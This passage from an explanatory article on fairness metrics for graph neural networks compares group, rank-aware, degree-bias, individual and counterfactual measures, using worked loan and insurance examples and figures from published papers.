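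They also tried a second rank-aware measure, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). It adds up the position weights that each kind of pair receives over the whole list, then compares the shares with the target once, by summing the absolute differences. MORAL did best on this measure too, but the two rank-aware measures sometimes ordered the other methods differently. On Pokec-n, one of two samples from the Pokec network, DetConstSort was slightly better than FairWalk by NDKL (0.02 against 0.03) but clearly worse by AWRF (0.12 against 0.06).

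Oldenburg and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond the original paper. In the first, they divided the ages in Credit into up to ten categories. ΔDP stayed tiny throughout, while NDKL and AWRF rose steadily with the number of kinds of pairs. They attribute part of the steeper rise in NDKL to its formula, which counts a deviation again at every position. In the second, they generated networks of 1,000 nodes with varying homophily. Exposure was usually most uneven when about 60% of links were within groups, and ΔDP barely changed.

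### The existing graph as a target

NDKL uses the existing graph as the ideal. If only 5% of current links cross between groups, a ranking with 5% cross-group pairs gets an excellent score, even though dyadic fairness was meant to counteract that pattern. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this and claim only that a low NDKL shows a model hasn't amplified existing bias, not that the model is fair. Even that can be hard to establish, because a target taken from today's links includes both the homophily people choose and the homophily that earlier recommendations created. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) points out that static measures can't separate the two.

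The target also has to come from the right attribute. Mattos and colleagues describe gender as the sensitive attribute in Pokec-n and list 5% of its links as cross-group, but Oldenburg and colleagues used gender and counted 54%. The 5% figure probably describes region, since it is close to the share of links between regions in Dai and Wang's Pokec sample. For the other sample, Pokec-z, one of the rerun's tables gives a cross-group share of 5% and another implies 55%. An error this large would hide the differences between methods, because a ranking with 54% cross-group pairs throughout would have an NDKL of about 0.95 or more against a 5% target.

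### Distance between the members of a pair

A different objection to ΔDP, made by Marey and colleagues in *k-hop Fairness*, is that it pools node pairs at every distance in the graph. A model can most easily raise cross-group scores by suggesting links where the groups already mix. This improves ΔDP but doesn't help members deep inside a segregated cluster.

Their alternative fixes a distance of $k$ steps. For each node $v$, it averages the model's scores over all nodes exactly $k$ steps away, counting only the scores for members of group $s$ and treating the rest as zero. It then averages the results over the nodes of each group, giving every node equal weight, and calls this $\phi^{(k)}_{s_1 \to s}$ for source group $s_1$. The fairness gap is the largest difference between two source groups in their access to the same group:

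$$NF^{(k)} = \max_{s} \max_{s_1 \neq s_2} |\phi^{(k)}_{s_1 \to s} - \phi^{(k)}_{s_2 \to s}|$$

A site could use this to check suggestions two steps away separately from those three steps away, much as LinkedIn labels them. When Marey and colleagues replaced the scores with the actual make-up of each neighbourhood, the differences between groups were always largest at one step, but a network of political blogs also had a marked difference at four. Models tended to be least fair at the distances where the graph was most biased. Nodes one step apart are already linked, so the one-step gap is the least useful for judging suggestions. For the same reason, the paper's correction method could reduce this gap without lowering AUC, while reducing the two-step gap could lower AUC considerably.

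Groups can occupy different positions in a graph in ways other than homophily. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, generated 1,024 artificial graphs for each of three kinds of social network, varying group sizes and homophily. Fairness scores for links depended on other features of the graph even when homophily was constant. They examined, for example, how many links the members of each group have, which affects their chances of getting new ones.

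### Well and poorly connected nodes

A node's degree is its number of links. GNNs often classify high-degree nodes more accurately than low-degree ones, which researchers call degree bias. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a celebrity with many followers and an ordinary person with few. Researchers can measure the bias without a sensitive attribute by comparing performance at different degrees. The argument that it is unfair depends on who has few links. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, mention junior researchers, whose suitability as collaborators a model might misjudge, and people whose papers are rarely cited.

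A survey of 38 papers on degree bias found that the proposed explanations were often untested and sometimes contradictory. The most common explanation, given in 21 papers, was that a low-degree node's neighbourhood contains too little information or too much noise. Some papers claimed that the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, while others claimed that these representations vary more.

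Their own analysis uses the margin by which a model prefers the right class to a wrong one. The margin is random because the node features are. If a node's average margin favours the right class, the probability of preferring the wrong one satisfies

$$P(\text{error}) \leq \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{(\text{average margin})^2}{\text{variance of the margin}}$$

With an average margin of 2 and a variance of 1, $R$ is 4 and the error probability is at most 20%. If the variance is 4, this upper bound rises to 50%.

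A node's degree affects the guaranteed minimum for $R$ through the variety of its neighbours. Two independent random picks from a node's $d$ neighbours have a $1/d$ chance of being the same. In a simplified one-layer GNN, the minimum is proportional to $1/(1+1/d)$, which is 0.5 for one link, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, so the first few links raise it most. This is the noise reduction from averaging described in the first section, and it supports the most popular explanation.

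$R$ also depends on whether the neighbours resemble the node's class. In a heterophilic graph, extra links bring in more misleading evidence, so a high degree may not help. Subramonian and colleagues tested eight datasets and saw no clear degree bias on the two heterophilic ones, chameleon and squirrel. On the others, errors generally became less severe as degree rose.

Those experiments matter because the theorem gives only an upper bound on error. The bound can guarantee good results for a high-degree node, but a loose bound for a low-degree node doesn't prove that the model does badly there. The paper notes that a matching lower bound would need further assumptions.

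The analysis also explains why earlier papers disagreed about variance. If a GNN takes a plain average of the neighbours, the representations of low-degree nodes have a similar centre to those of high-degree nodes but a wider spread. Under the standard GCN's weighting scheme, a representation grows roughly with the square root of the node's degree, so low-degree nodes have a narrower spread but lie closer to the boundary between classes. In both cases, low-degree nodes are more likely to be misclassified.

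The GCN scheme also affects training. A single training step can change a node's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its degree, so the limit is five times higher for a node with 25 links than for a node with one. On CiteSeer, a citation network, the loss fell faster for high-degree nodes than for low-degree nodes under this scheme, while under plain averaging the loss curves for the two groups overlapped for about the first 20 passes through the data. With enough training, all the models reached their highest possible training accuracy, often close to 100%. A performance gap between high- and low-degree nodes measured early in training can therefore partly reflect slower learning on low-degree nodes.

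Newer papers mostly propose remedies, and they differ in how they report the gap. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports accuracy on the Cora citation network for each degree from 0 to 7, leaving out higher degrees because some of those groups are very small. Its method improved accuracy on nodes with one link by more than 10% over a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Accuracy by degree shows whether a gap closed because poorly connected nodes improved or because well-connected ones got worse.

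### The same symbols for different groups

Other papers reduce degree bias to one or two numbers, and some call them ΔSP and ΔEO. Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, compare the 20% of test nodes with the fewest neighbours and the 20% with the most, and leave out the remaining 60%. With $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the shares in the two groups and $C$ for the set of classes, their measures are

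$$\Delta_{SP} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} |P_1(\hat{y}=c) - P_2(\hat{y}=c)|$$

$$\Delta_{EO} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} |P_1(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c) - P_2(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c)|$$

This ΔEO is a performance gap because it compares how often the model correctly labels nodes of each class in the two groups. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, it was 34.3 points for GIN and 11.0 for GAT, both standard GNNs.

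ΔSP is harder to justify here. The classes are things like research topics and product types, and no paper benefits from being assigned one topic instead of another. If rarely cited papers cover different topics from often cited ones, a perfect classifier will have a ΔSP above zero. This may happen with CiteSeer, one of the datasets that Hoang and colleagues use, since Subramonian and colleagues noticed that its lowest-degree nodes were concentrated in a few classes. Dividing by the number of classes also limits ΔSP to a maximum of 67 points with three classes and 20 with ten, whereas the multi-class formula in the previous section can reach 100 with any number of classes.

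ΔSP has a third meaning in link prediction. *FairWire* (2024) uses it for the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs, which other papers write as ΔDP. *FUGNN* (2024), like many other papers, keeps the usual meaning from node classification.

| Paper | Groups in ΔSP | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| *FUGNN* | Nodes with different sensitive attributes | Rate of positive predictions |
| *FairWire* | Same-group and cross-group pairs | Predicted links |
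| Hoang and colleagues | Nodes with few and with many neighbours | Share of nodes assigned to each class, averaged over classes |

Hoang and colleagues use datasets whose nodes are papers, products and web pages, so a low ΔSP on these datasets is no evidence that the same model would treat men and women equally.

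## Individual fairness: do similar nodes get similar predictions?

A model can have no gap between groups and still treat two nearly identical people very differently, as long as such cases balance out in the averages. Individual fairness compares people directly and requires similar individuals to get similar predictions. Dwork and colleagues wrote this as a Lipschitz condition:

$$D(f(x), f(y)) \le L \cdot d(x, y)$$

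Here $d$ is the distance between two people, $D$ is the distance between the outcomes the model $f$ gives them, and $L$ is a constant. The closer two people are, the less their outcomes may differ. The condition doesn't use a sensitive attribute.

### A weighted sum of differences

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, adapted this condition to graphs. They start from a similarity matrix $S$, whose entry $S_{ij}$ says how alike nodes $i$ and $j$ are, and ask that every pair satisfy

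$$\|y_i - y_j\|^2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}}$$

where $y_i$ is the model's output for node $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Few models could satisfy this for every pair, so Kang and colleagues multiply both sides by $S_{ij}$ and add up the pairs:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,\|y_i - y_j\|^2$$

A model passes if this total is at most $\epsilon$ times the number of pairs with a similarity above zero. Dong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark uses the plain distance instead of its square.

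Suppose a lender's model scores three clients, giving Ana 0.9, Ben 0.6 and Cara 0.1. Ana and Ben have a similarity of 1, and Cara has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them.

| Pair | Similarity | Distance | Weighted distance | Weighted square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.128 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Total | | | 0.56 | 0.268 |

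Squaring changes which pair of clients contributes most to the total. In the plain version, more than half of the total comes from Ana and Ben, the two clients who ought to be treated alike. In the squared version, the largest part comes from Ana and Cara, who have little in common and may well deserve different scores.

Adding up the pairs also weakens the original condition, because a model can pass overall while breaking the rule for one pair. With a tolerance of 0.1, the squared distance between Ana and Cara is 0.64, which is over its limit of 0.5, but the total is 0.268, which is within its limit of 0.3.

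Papers also count the pairs differently. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) halves the sum over all $i$ and $j$, so each pair counts once, as in Kang and colleagues' measure. The benchmark's formula counts each pair twice, which would make the plain total 1.12. In *FairExpand* (2025), Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues equate the double sum with an expression half as large.

### Shrunken scores and larger graphs

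Suppose a developer moves every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that Ana gets 0.54, Ben 0.51 and Cara 0.46. The plain total falls from 0.56 to 0.056, and the squared total falls to a hundredth of what it was. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender still approves Ana and Ben and refuses Cara. Accuracy, AUC and the group gaps in decisions stay the same.

On Coauthor, a network of researchers, Salganik and colleagues measured a bias of about 658,000 for the GFairHint method and 33,000 for a vanilla GCN, though the two models' F1 scores were almost equal (0.91 and 0.92). The higher bias may mean that GFairHint treats similar researchers less alike, but larger or more confident outputs could also raise the total without changing anyone's predicted class.

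Like the group gaps, the bias is zero for a model that gives every node the same output, because the measure penalises treating similar nodes differently but not treating dissimilar nodes identically. In the same experiments, PFR, a method that ignores the graph, reached a bias of 0.00 on the Cora citation network, but its F1 was 0.37, compared with 0.86 for the GCN.

A lower total can also reflect a real improvement. One of Kang and colleagues' corrections computes new outputs that stay close to the old ones but have less bias. With equal weight on both aims, the three clients' scores become 0.72, 0.62 and 0.26. The gap between Ana and Ben shrinks to less than a third of its former size, while the gap between Ana and Cara only falls from 0.80 to 0.45. The correction mostly brings the similar pair closer together, but it also compresses the scores overall, and the total doesn't separate the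 two effects.

The plain total also depends on the size of the graph. Suppose the lender opens a second branch with three clients who match the first three in their predictions and in their similarity to one another. If no client resembles anyone at the other branch, the total doubles to 1.12, although each client is treated the same as before. If clients at different branches do resemble each other, the total grows faster, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of nodes. German, with 1,000 clients, has 499,500 pairs, and Credit, with 30,000, has about 450 million.

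Totals can also differ between graphs of similar size. The Pokec-z and Pokec-n samples have nearly the same number of users, but in the benchmark the vanilla GNN's total was 2.5 million on Pokec-z, about 450 times its total of 5,500 on Pokec-n. Different similarity matrices or output scales could explain this, but we can't tell from the totals alone which graph's users were treated more fairly.

One remedy is to divide by the total similarity. Dong and colleagues' survey gives this version, called consistency, where 1 is best:

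$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}\,|\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j|}{\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}}$$

For Ana, Ben and Cara, this is $1 - 0.56/1.4$, or 0.60, and the second branch doesn't change it. Shrinking the scores still raises it to 0.96.

### Comparing rankings

*Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2021) proposed REDRESS, a method that compares rankings instead. The survey gives two reasons for this. A distance that counts as small for one person may be large for another, and the Lipschitz condition compares distances in two different spaces, which makes the constant $L$ hard to choose.

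For each node, one ranks all the other nodes twice, by their similarity in $S$ and by the similarity of their outputs. The usual measure of agreement is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@k, which comes from research on search engines. If $r_p$ is the node in place $p$ of the output ranking for node $i$, and $s_p$ is the node in place $p$ of the ranking by $S$, a simple version is

$$\text{NDCG@}k(i) = \frac{\sum_{p=1}^{k} S_{i r_p} / \log_2(p+1)}{\sum_{p=1}^{k} S_{i s_p} / \log_2(p+1)}$$

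The model's score is the average over all nodes. A score of 1 means that the most similar nodes are at the top of the output rankings, in the right order.

Ana and Ben are each other's closest match in both $S$ and the scores. Cara is equally similar to Ana and Ben, so her ranking can list them in either order. NDCG@2 is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 when the scores shrink. The next table adds a model that swaps Ben's and Cara's scores.

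| Scores for Ana, Ben, Cara | Weighted sum | Consistency | NDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.54, 0.51, 0.46 | 0.056 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.54, 0.46, 0.51 | 0.096 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The model in the last row places Ana closer to Cara than to Ben, yet it scores better than the model in the first row on the weighted sum and on consistency. The model in the first row scores better only on NDCG.

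A model can have a perfect NDCG and still lead to different decisions for similar people. If the lender's cut-off is 0.7, the first model approves Ana and refuses Ben, even though their similarity is 1. NDCG also depends on the choice of $k$. The swapped model gets every order wrong that it could, but still scores 0.83 with $k=2$ and only 0.47 with $k=1$. The benchmark uses $k=10$, so the result for a Pokec-z user depends on the top ten places in two rankings of 67,795 other users. If a model gives everyone the same score, the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

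### Individual fairness for each group

A model might treat similar men alike but similar women erratically. To detect this, Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, introduced the group disparity of individual fairness, or GDIF. If $B_i$ is the weighted sum for group $i$, then

$$\text{GDIF} = \sum_{i<j} \max\left(\frac{B_i}{B_j}, \frac{B_j}{B_i}\right)$$

With two groups, the best GDIF is 1. If the sum is 0.56 for men and 0.28 for women, GDIF is 2, and dividing everyone's scores by ten doesn't change it. As with ΔUtility, a developer could reach the best value by making the model worse for the better-served group, here by treating similar women less alike. The best value is higher with more groups because the formula adds up all the pairs of groups, so three equal groups have a GDIF of 3.

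Group size can distort the ratio if $B_i$ is a raw sum, because a larger group will usually have a larger $B_i$ even when the model treats both groups' members equally well. Averaging over the similar pairs in each group would avoid this, but the benchmark's formula doesn't show any such division. Its GDIF values for the vanilla GNN range from 112 to 232, so they are presumably percentages. The highest, on Pokec-n, would then mean that one group's $B_i$ was 2.3 times the other's.

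Like the group measures, these three measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the benchmark, each of the three methods did best on the measure it was designed to improve.

### Who supplies the similarity matrix?

All of these measures depend on $S$, which Kang and colleagues treat as an input. Their definition works with any similarity measure, so whoever supplies the matrix decides who counts as similar, which is a moral question. The survey lists three sources for the matrix: node attributes, graph structure and expert knowledge.

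Dina, Emil and Faye are three other clients. Dina and Emil have identical files but no contacts in common. Dina and Faye have the same four contacts but very different files. A loan officer who knows all three considers Emil and Faye equally deserving, because Faye's low income is due to a year of parental leave. Similarity can therefore be based on files, contacts or the officer's judgment, and for simplicity each basis gives 1 to its matching pair and 0 to the other pairs. One model scores Dina, Emil and Faye 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8.

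| Source of similarity | Matching pair | Weighted sum, first model | Weighted sum, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Dina and Emil | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contacts | Dina and Faye | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loan officer | Emil and Faye | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first model is perfectly fair when similarity is measured from the files, and the second when it is measured from the contacts. The two models are equally unfair when the loan officer judges who is similar.

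The first model behaves like an MLP, which uses only the files, and the second is closer to a GNN. Since Dina and Faye have the same four contacts, one round of plain averaging removes four fifths of the difference between their features. A matrix based on shared contacts will therefore tend to favour models that average over neighbours, regardless of how good their decisions are.

Researchers must also choose how to measure similarity between files. Many papers use cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. A client with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 30,000 has a cosine similarity of 1 to a client with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 10,000. The features may also reflect past discrimination. If employers underpaid one group, its members will look less similar to equally able people in the other group, and the measure will then allow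 different scores for them.

Kang and colleagues tested two similarity matrices, one based on the Jaccard index (the number of neighbours two nodes share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours they have in total) and the other on cosine similarity. The choice of matrix changed how correcting for bias affected link prediction. On a network of interacting proteins, they applied the same correction to the output of LINE, a method that computes embeddings from links. The correction cut the measured bias by 90% with the Jaccard matrix and by 97% with the cosine matrix. But AUC for link prediction rose from 68.2% to 71.3% with the Jaccard matrix and fell to 63.4% with the cosine matrix.

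### When features and links disagree

Researchers have recently tried to combine node features with graph structure. Sium, Li and Varshney argue in *Individual Fairness in Graphs Using Local and Global Structural Information* that earlier work considered only node features and that fairness should also account for structure. Their description of earlier work is too strong, since some of it used matrices based on shared neighbours, but few papers used both features and structure.

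In *SaGIF*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often the sources disagree. For each node, they listed the ten most similar nodes by features and the ten most similar by links, then calculated the share in both lists. They call this share "similarity consistency", which is unrelated to the consistency measure above. On a citation network and two co-authorship networks, most nodes had a low share, so the disagreement in the three-client example is common in real graphs.

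They then trained a GCN and SGC, a simplified version that omits the nonlinear functions between layers. NDCG@10 tended to be higher for nodes with more overlap, whichever source the matrix came from. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is the source of individual unfairness in GNNs. Their explanation is plausible, because a GNN mixes features along links and can't easily match two conflicting rankings. But the evidence is a correlation, and nodes with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways, such as belonging to tight communities.

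The paper offers two similarity matrices that combine features with graph structure. Topology fusion links each node to the nodes with the most similar features, takes a weighted average of this new graph and the original one, and calls two nodes similar if they have similar links in the result. Feature fusion adds each node's shortest-path distances to other nodes as extra features, then computes cosine similarity on the enlarged feature set. A combined matrix could rate Dina as partly similar to both Emil and Faye, so neither model would get a perfect score. The models' ranking would depend on the weight given to features and to graph structure. Zhu and colleagues set this weight to one half in topology fusion, and nothing in the data shows that this value is morally right.

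Their method, SaGIF, gives a GNN a second set of representations that encode the combined similarities. They compared it with a vanilla model, PFR, InFoRM and REDRESS on six graphs, five runs each. SaGIF had the best average rank on NDCG@10, narrowly ahead of REDRESS with a GCN (1.83 against 2.00) and further ahead with SGC (1.33 against 2.00). The gains with a GCN were mostly small. Compared with the vanilla model, NDCG@10 rose by less than one point on four graphs and by 7.5 points on one, and fell slightly on the sixth.

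Changing the type of GNN sometimes had a much larger effect:

| NDCG@10 (%) | Vanilla GCN | SaGIF with GCN | Vanilla SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (citations) | 33.3 | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| Coauthor-CS (co-authorship) | 45.6 | 53.1 | 72.6 |

On both graphs, a plain SGC scored far higher than a GCN with the fairness method, though its AUC was slightly lower.

To keep the comparison with earlier papers fair, Zhu and colleagues computed all the fairness scores from feature similarity alone and used the combined matrices only to guide training. The results therefore show that SaGIF can improve agreement with the features, but not whether the combined matrices identify similar people any better.

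### Matrices with missing entries

Expert judgement is the source closest to the moral idea, but collecting it is slow. At one pair a minute, an expert would need more than 1,000 eight-hour days to judge every pair in German, one of the field's smaller graphs. Salganik and colleagues therefore assume that experts have judged only some pairs. Their method, FairExpand, first trains a GNN with a penalty on the weighted sum for the known pairs. A second model then predicts which other pairs are similar, and the two steps alternate for 15 rounds.

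They tested it on six graphs and measured bias against the full matrix for the test nodes. On Coauthor, it reduced bias much further than InFoRM did, but it also lost more F1.

| Model on Coauthor | Bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GCN | 32,624 | 0.92 |
| InFoRM | 8,021 | 0.88 |
| FairExpand without random pairs | 5,141 | 0.82 |
| FairExpand | 2,780 | 0.78 |

The last two rows suggest another explanation for part of the improvement. In each round, FairExpand adds some random pairs and treats them as similar so that training reaches more of the graph. This also pulls together the outputs of nodes that may have nothing in common, and shrinking the differences between outputs overall lowers the weighted sum whatever the true similarities are. Evaluating with NDCG would help separate this overall shrinking from improvement specific to similar nodes.

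Salganik and colleagues simulated the expert judgements by computing cosine similarity between features and then hiding most of the results. The experiments therefore test how well the method works when entries are missing from a feature-based matrix. A real expert's judgements might differ systematically from feature similarity, as the loan officer's did about Faye, and the method might then spread similarity to the wrong pairs.

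### Testing with matched pairs

Software testers avoid the matrix by using a much narrower idea of similarity. They create two records that are identical except for a protected attribute, such as gender, and check whether the model's prediction changes. In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Nasiri (2025) plans to adapt this test to GNNs. A search of five digital libraries found 1,118 papers on individual fairness in AI, 136 of which met the criteria for review. Nasiri found no dedicated research on fairness testing for GNNs.

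On a graph, the test cases also need realistic links. The plan is to generate records that keep each node's number of links and the make-up of its neighbourhood, and to try the framework on graph-based language models at the consulting firm Deloitte. The paper describes the first year of a doctoral project and has no experimental results. Its example of a rule for recognising violations, the statistical parity difference, does not match the individual test, because it is a group measure that can be zero while individual pairs fail.

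Even a finished test of this kind would cover only part of individual fairness. Dina, Emil and Faye could all be women of the same age and ethnicity, and changing one of those attributes might leave all their scores the same. Both models would then pass, although each gives very different scores to two clients whom the loan officer considers equally deserving.

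## Causal measures: would the prediction change with the sensitive attribute?

The matched-pair test changes only the sensitive attribute in a person's record. But a different gender or race might also have changed the person's income, education and friends. Causal measures of fairness are meant to include these effects. They compare the model's prediction for a person with the prediction for the same person had the sensitive attribute been different, so computing them requires a theory of what the attribute affects.

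### Counterfactual fairness

A structural causal model is such a theory written as equations. Each equation computes one observed variable from its direct causes and unmeasured background factors. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph, whose nodes are variables such as gender and income, not the people in the network.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example in which a tax authority predicts who has committed fraud. They assume that nationality affects income:

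$$I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U$$

Here $N$ is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, $I$ is income on a scale from 0 to 1, and $U$ covers everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. To find his income as an immigrant, we first work out $U = 0.9 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.2$ (abduction). We then set $N$ to 0 (action) and recompute his income (prediction), which gives 0.7. The fraud model treats Bob fairly if it makes the same prediction for an immigrant with an income of 0.7 as for a local with an income of 0.9.

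Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a general definition. Write $S$ for the sensitive attribute, $X$ for the other features and $U$ for the background factors. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with $X=x$ and $S=s$, every other value $s'$ and every outcome $y$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s)$$

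The subscript $S \leftarrow s'$ means setting $S$ to $s'$ and recomputing everything $S$ affects. Both sides condition on the person's real data because those data are the evidence about $U$.

Deleting the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs can make a fair model unfair. "Counterfactual Fairness" shows this with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. In the simplest version, $X = S + U$, where $X$ is the taste for red cars, $S$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness. An insurer that sets prices from $X$ alone overcharges people of that race. An insurer that also uses race can compute $X - S$, which equals $U$, and set counterfactually fair prices from it.

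Kusner and colleagues also prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. There may be few such variables. In a study of data on 21,790 law students, they assumed that race and sex affected both exam scores and earlier grades, so they had to predict first-year grades from estimated background factors. Prediction error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the causal model.

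### The flip rate

The simplest graph version needs no causal model. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) take a trained GNN and, for each test node, switch the recorded sensitive attribute, leave everything else unchanged, and run the GNN again. The flip rate is the share of test nodes whose predicted label changes. They use it to evaluate NIFTY, a training method that pulls the representations of the original and altered nodes together and also requires stability under random noise.

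The flip rate detects direct use of a node's own sensitive attribute, but it can miss group disparities that arise through other inputs. Suppose a lender's GNN uses only the features of a client's neighbours, and approves clients whose neighbours mostly have high incomes. It approves 80 of the 100 clients in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B. Switching a client's recorded group changes none of the inputs to that client's prediction, so the flip rate is 0 while ΔSP is 60 percentage points.

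The number of nodes switched also matters. Agarwal and colleagues define the measure for one node at a time, but according to a later paper on the GEAR method, described below, NIFTY's training switches every node at once. Suppose a second model approves clients whose neighbours mostly belong to group A, again 80 in A and 20 in B, and every client has an odd number of neighbours.

| The model approves clients whose neighbours mostly | ΔSP (points) | Flip rate, one node at a time (%) | Flip rate, all nodes at once (%) |
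|---|---|---|---|
| have high incomes | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| belong to group A | 60 | 0 | 100 |

When everyone switches, a neighbourhood that was mostly A becomes mostly B, so the second model reverses all its decisions.

Most GNNs use a node's own features, but averaging them with its neighbours' features dilutes them. In Recidivism, a graph of 18,876 people released on bail, defendants have about 33 neighbours on average, so with plain averaging a typical defendant's own attribute makes up about 1/34 of the first layer's average. In Credit, it makes up about 1/10. A model could therefore have a lower flip rate on Recidivism, the denser graph, even if it relied on the attribute just as heavily.

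The flip rate can also penalise a fair model. In the insurance example, the fair rule uses $X - S$, so switching a driver's recorded race without changing the car shifts the result by one unit, which may change the decision. The unfair rule, which uses $X$ alone, has a flip rate of 0.

The flip rate and ΔSP also moved in opposite directions on real records. On Recidivism, NIFTY cut the flip rate of GraphSAGE, another standard GNN, from 6.4% to 0.5%, while ΔSP rose from 1.8 to 6.4 points.

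### Letting neighbours, features and links change

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object to the simple flip for two reasons. A neighbour's attribute can affect a client's prediction, and a client's own attribute can affect the client's other features and links. Their definition therefore covers the whole network. If $Z_i$ is the model's representation of node $i$, $X$ the features and $A$ the links, they require

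$$P((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow \mathbf{s}'} \mid X, A) = P((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow \mathbf{s}''} \mid X, A)$$

for any two ways, $\mathbf{s}'$ and $\mathbf{s}''$, of assigning the attribute to everyone in the network. With two groups, a network of just 30 people has more than a billion such assignments, so in practice one can only try a sample.

The training method GEAR works on a small subgraph around each node, containing the 20 nodes most important to it, including the node itself. An autoencoder (a network that compresses data and then rebuilds them) turns each node in the subgraph into a list of numbers, and is trained to rebuild the features and links from these numbers and the sensitive attributes. Meanwhile, a second network is trained to predict the subgraph's group make-up from the numbers, and the autoencoder is trained to prevent this. Ideally, the numbers then contain only the background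 factors, so the autoencoder has to use the sensitive attributes themselves to rebuild anything that depends on them.

GEAR can then change the attributes and rebuild the subgraph. One version switches the central node's attribute. Others, two by default, assign random attributes to the remaining nodes. If $z_i$ is the original representation of node $i$, $\bar{z}_i$ the one after switching the node itself and $\underline{z}_i$ the mean over the versions with altered neighbours, the training penalty is

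$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[(1-\lambda)\, d(z_i, \bar{z}_i) + \lambda\, d(z_i, \underline{z}_i)\big]$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ is 0.4 by default. A node with distances of 0.10 and 0.30 contributes 0.18. Because GEAR averages the altered representations before measuring the distance, opposite changes can cancel. If the representation were a single score, and one assignment of neighbours raised it by 0.3 while another lowered it by 0.3, the distance would be zero.

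For evaluation, Ma and colleagues generate versions of the whole network with 0%, 50% and 100% of the nodes in one group, and average the share of nodes whose predicted label changes. They call this average δCF.

The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a general framework for such methods, which generate counterfactual graphs and then train the model to give matching representations. Wo and colleagues object that GEAR's counterfactuals are still unrealistic. They define a counterfactual as a node with a different sensitive attribute, the same label and similar features. Using real nodes avoids inventing people, but it changes the question. Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two people with the same features is not a counterfactual comparison. For example, two drivers of red cars from different groups probably differ in how aggressively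 they drive.

### What one has to assume

These measures require a causal graph, and there are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible graphs for ten variables. Causal discovery algorithms can narrow the choice using data, but they often can't determine the direction of an arrow. Valério and colleagues tested how much this matters on 1,000 artificial records with a sensitive attribute and two features. The share of predictions that changed in the counterfactuals rose when they specified that the attribute came first in the causal order, and fell when they ruled out an arrow from the attribute to either feature.

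A model can be made counterfactually fair even when the causal graph is only partly known. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables by whether the sensitive attribute definitely, possibly or definitely doesn't affect them, and build the model from those it definitely doesn't affect. If nothing in the graph causes the attribute, this works as well as it would with the whole graph known. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

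Hidden common causes, or confounders, are a problem for the other methods too. Suppose region is the sensitive attribute, and parents' wealth affects both where people live and how much they earn. Part of the income difference between regions is then due to parents' wealth. A generator that doesn't account for this would change a client's income too much when it changes the region. The 2021 thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* shows how to calculate the worst-case effect of a given amount of confounding on counterfactual fairness.

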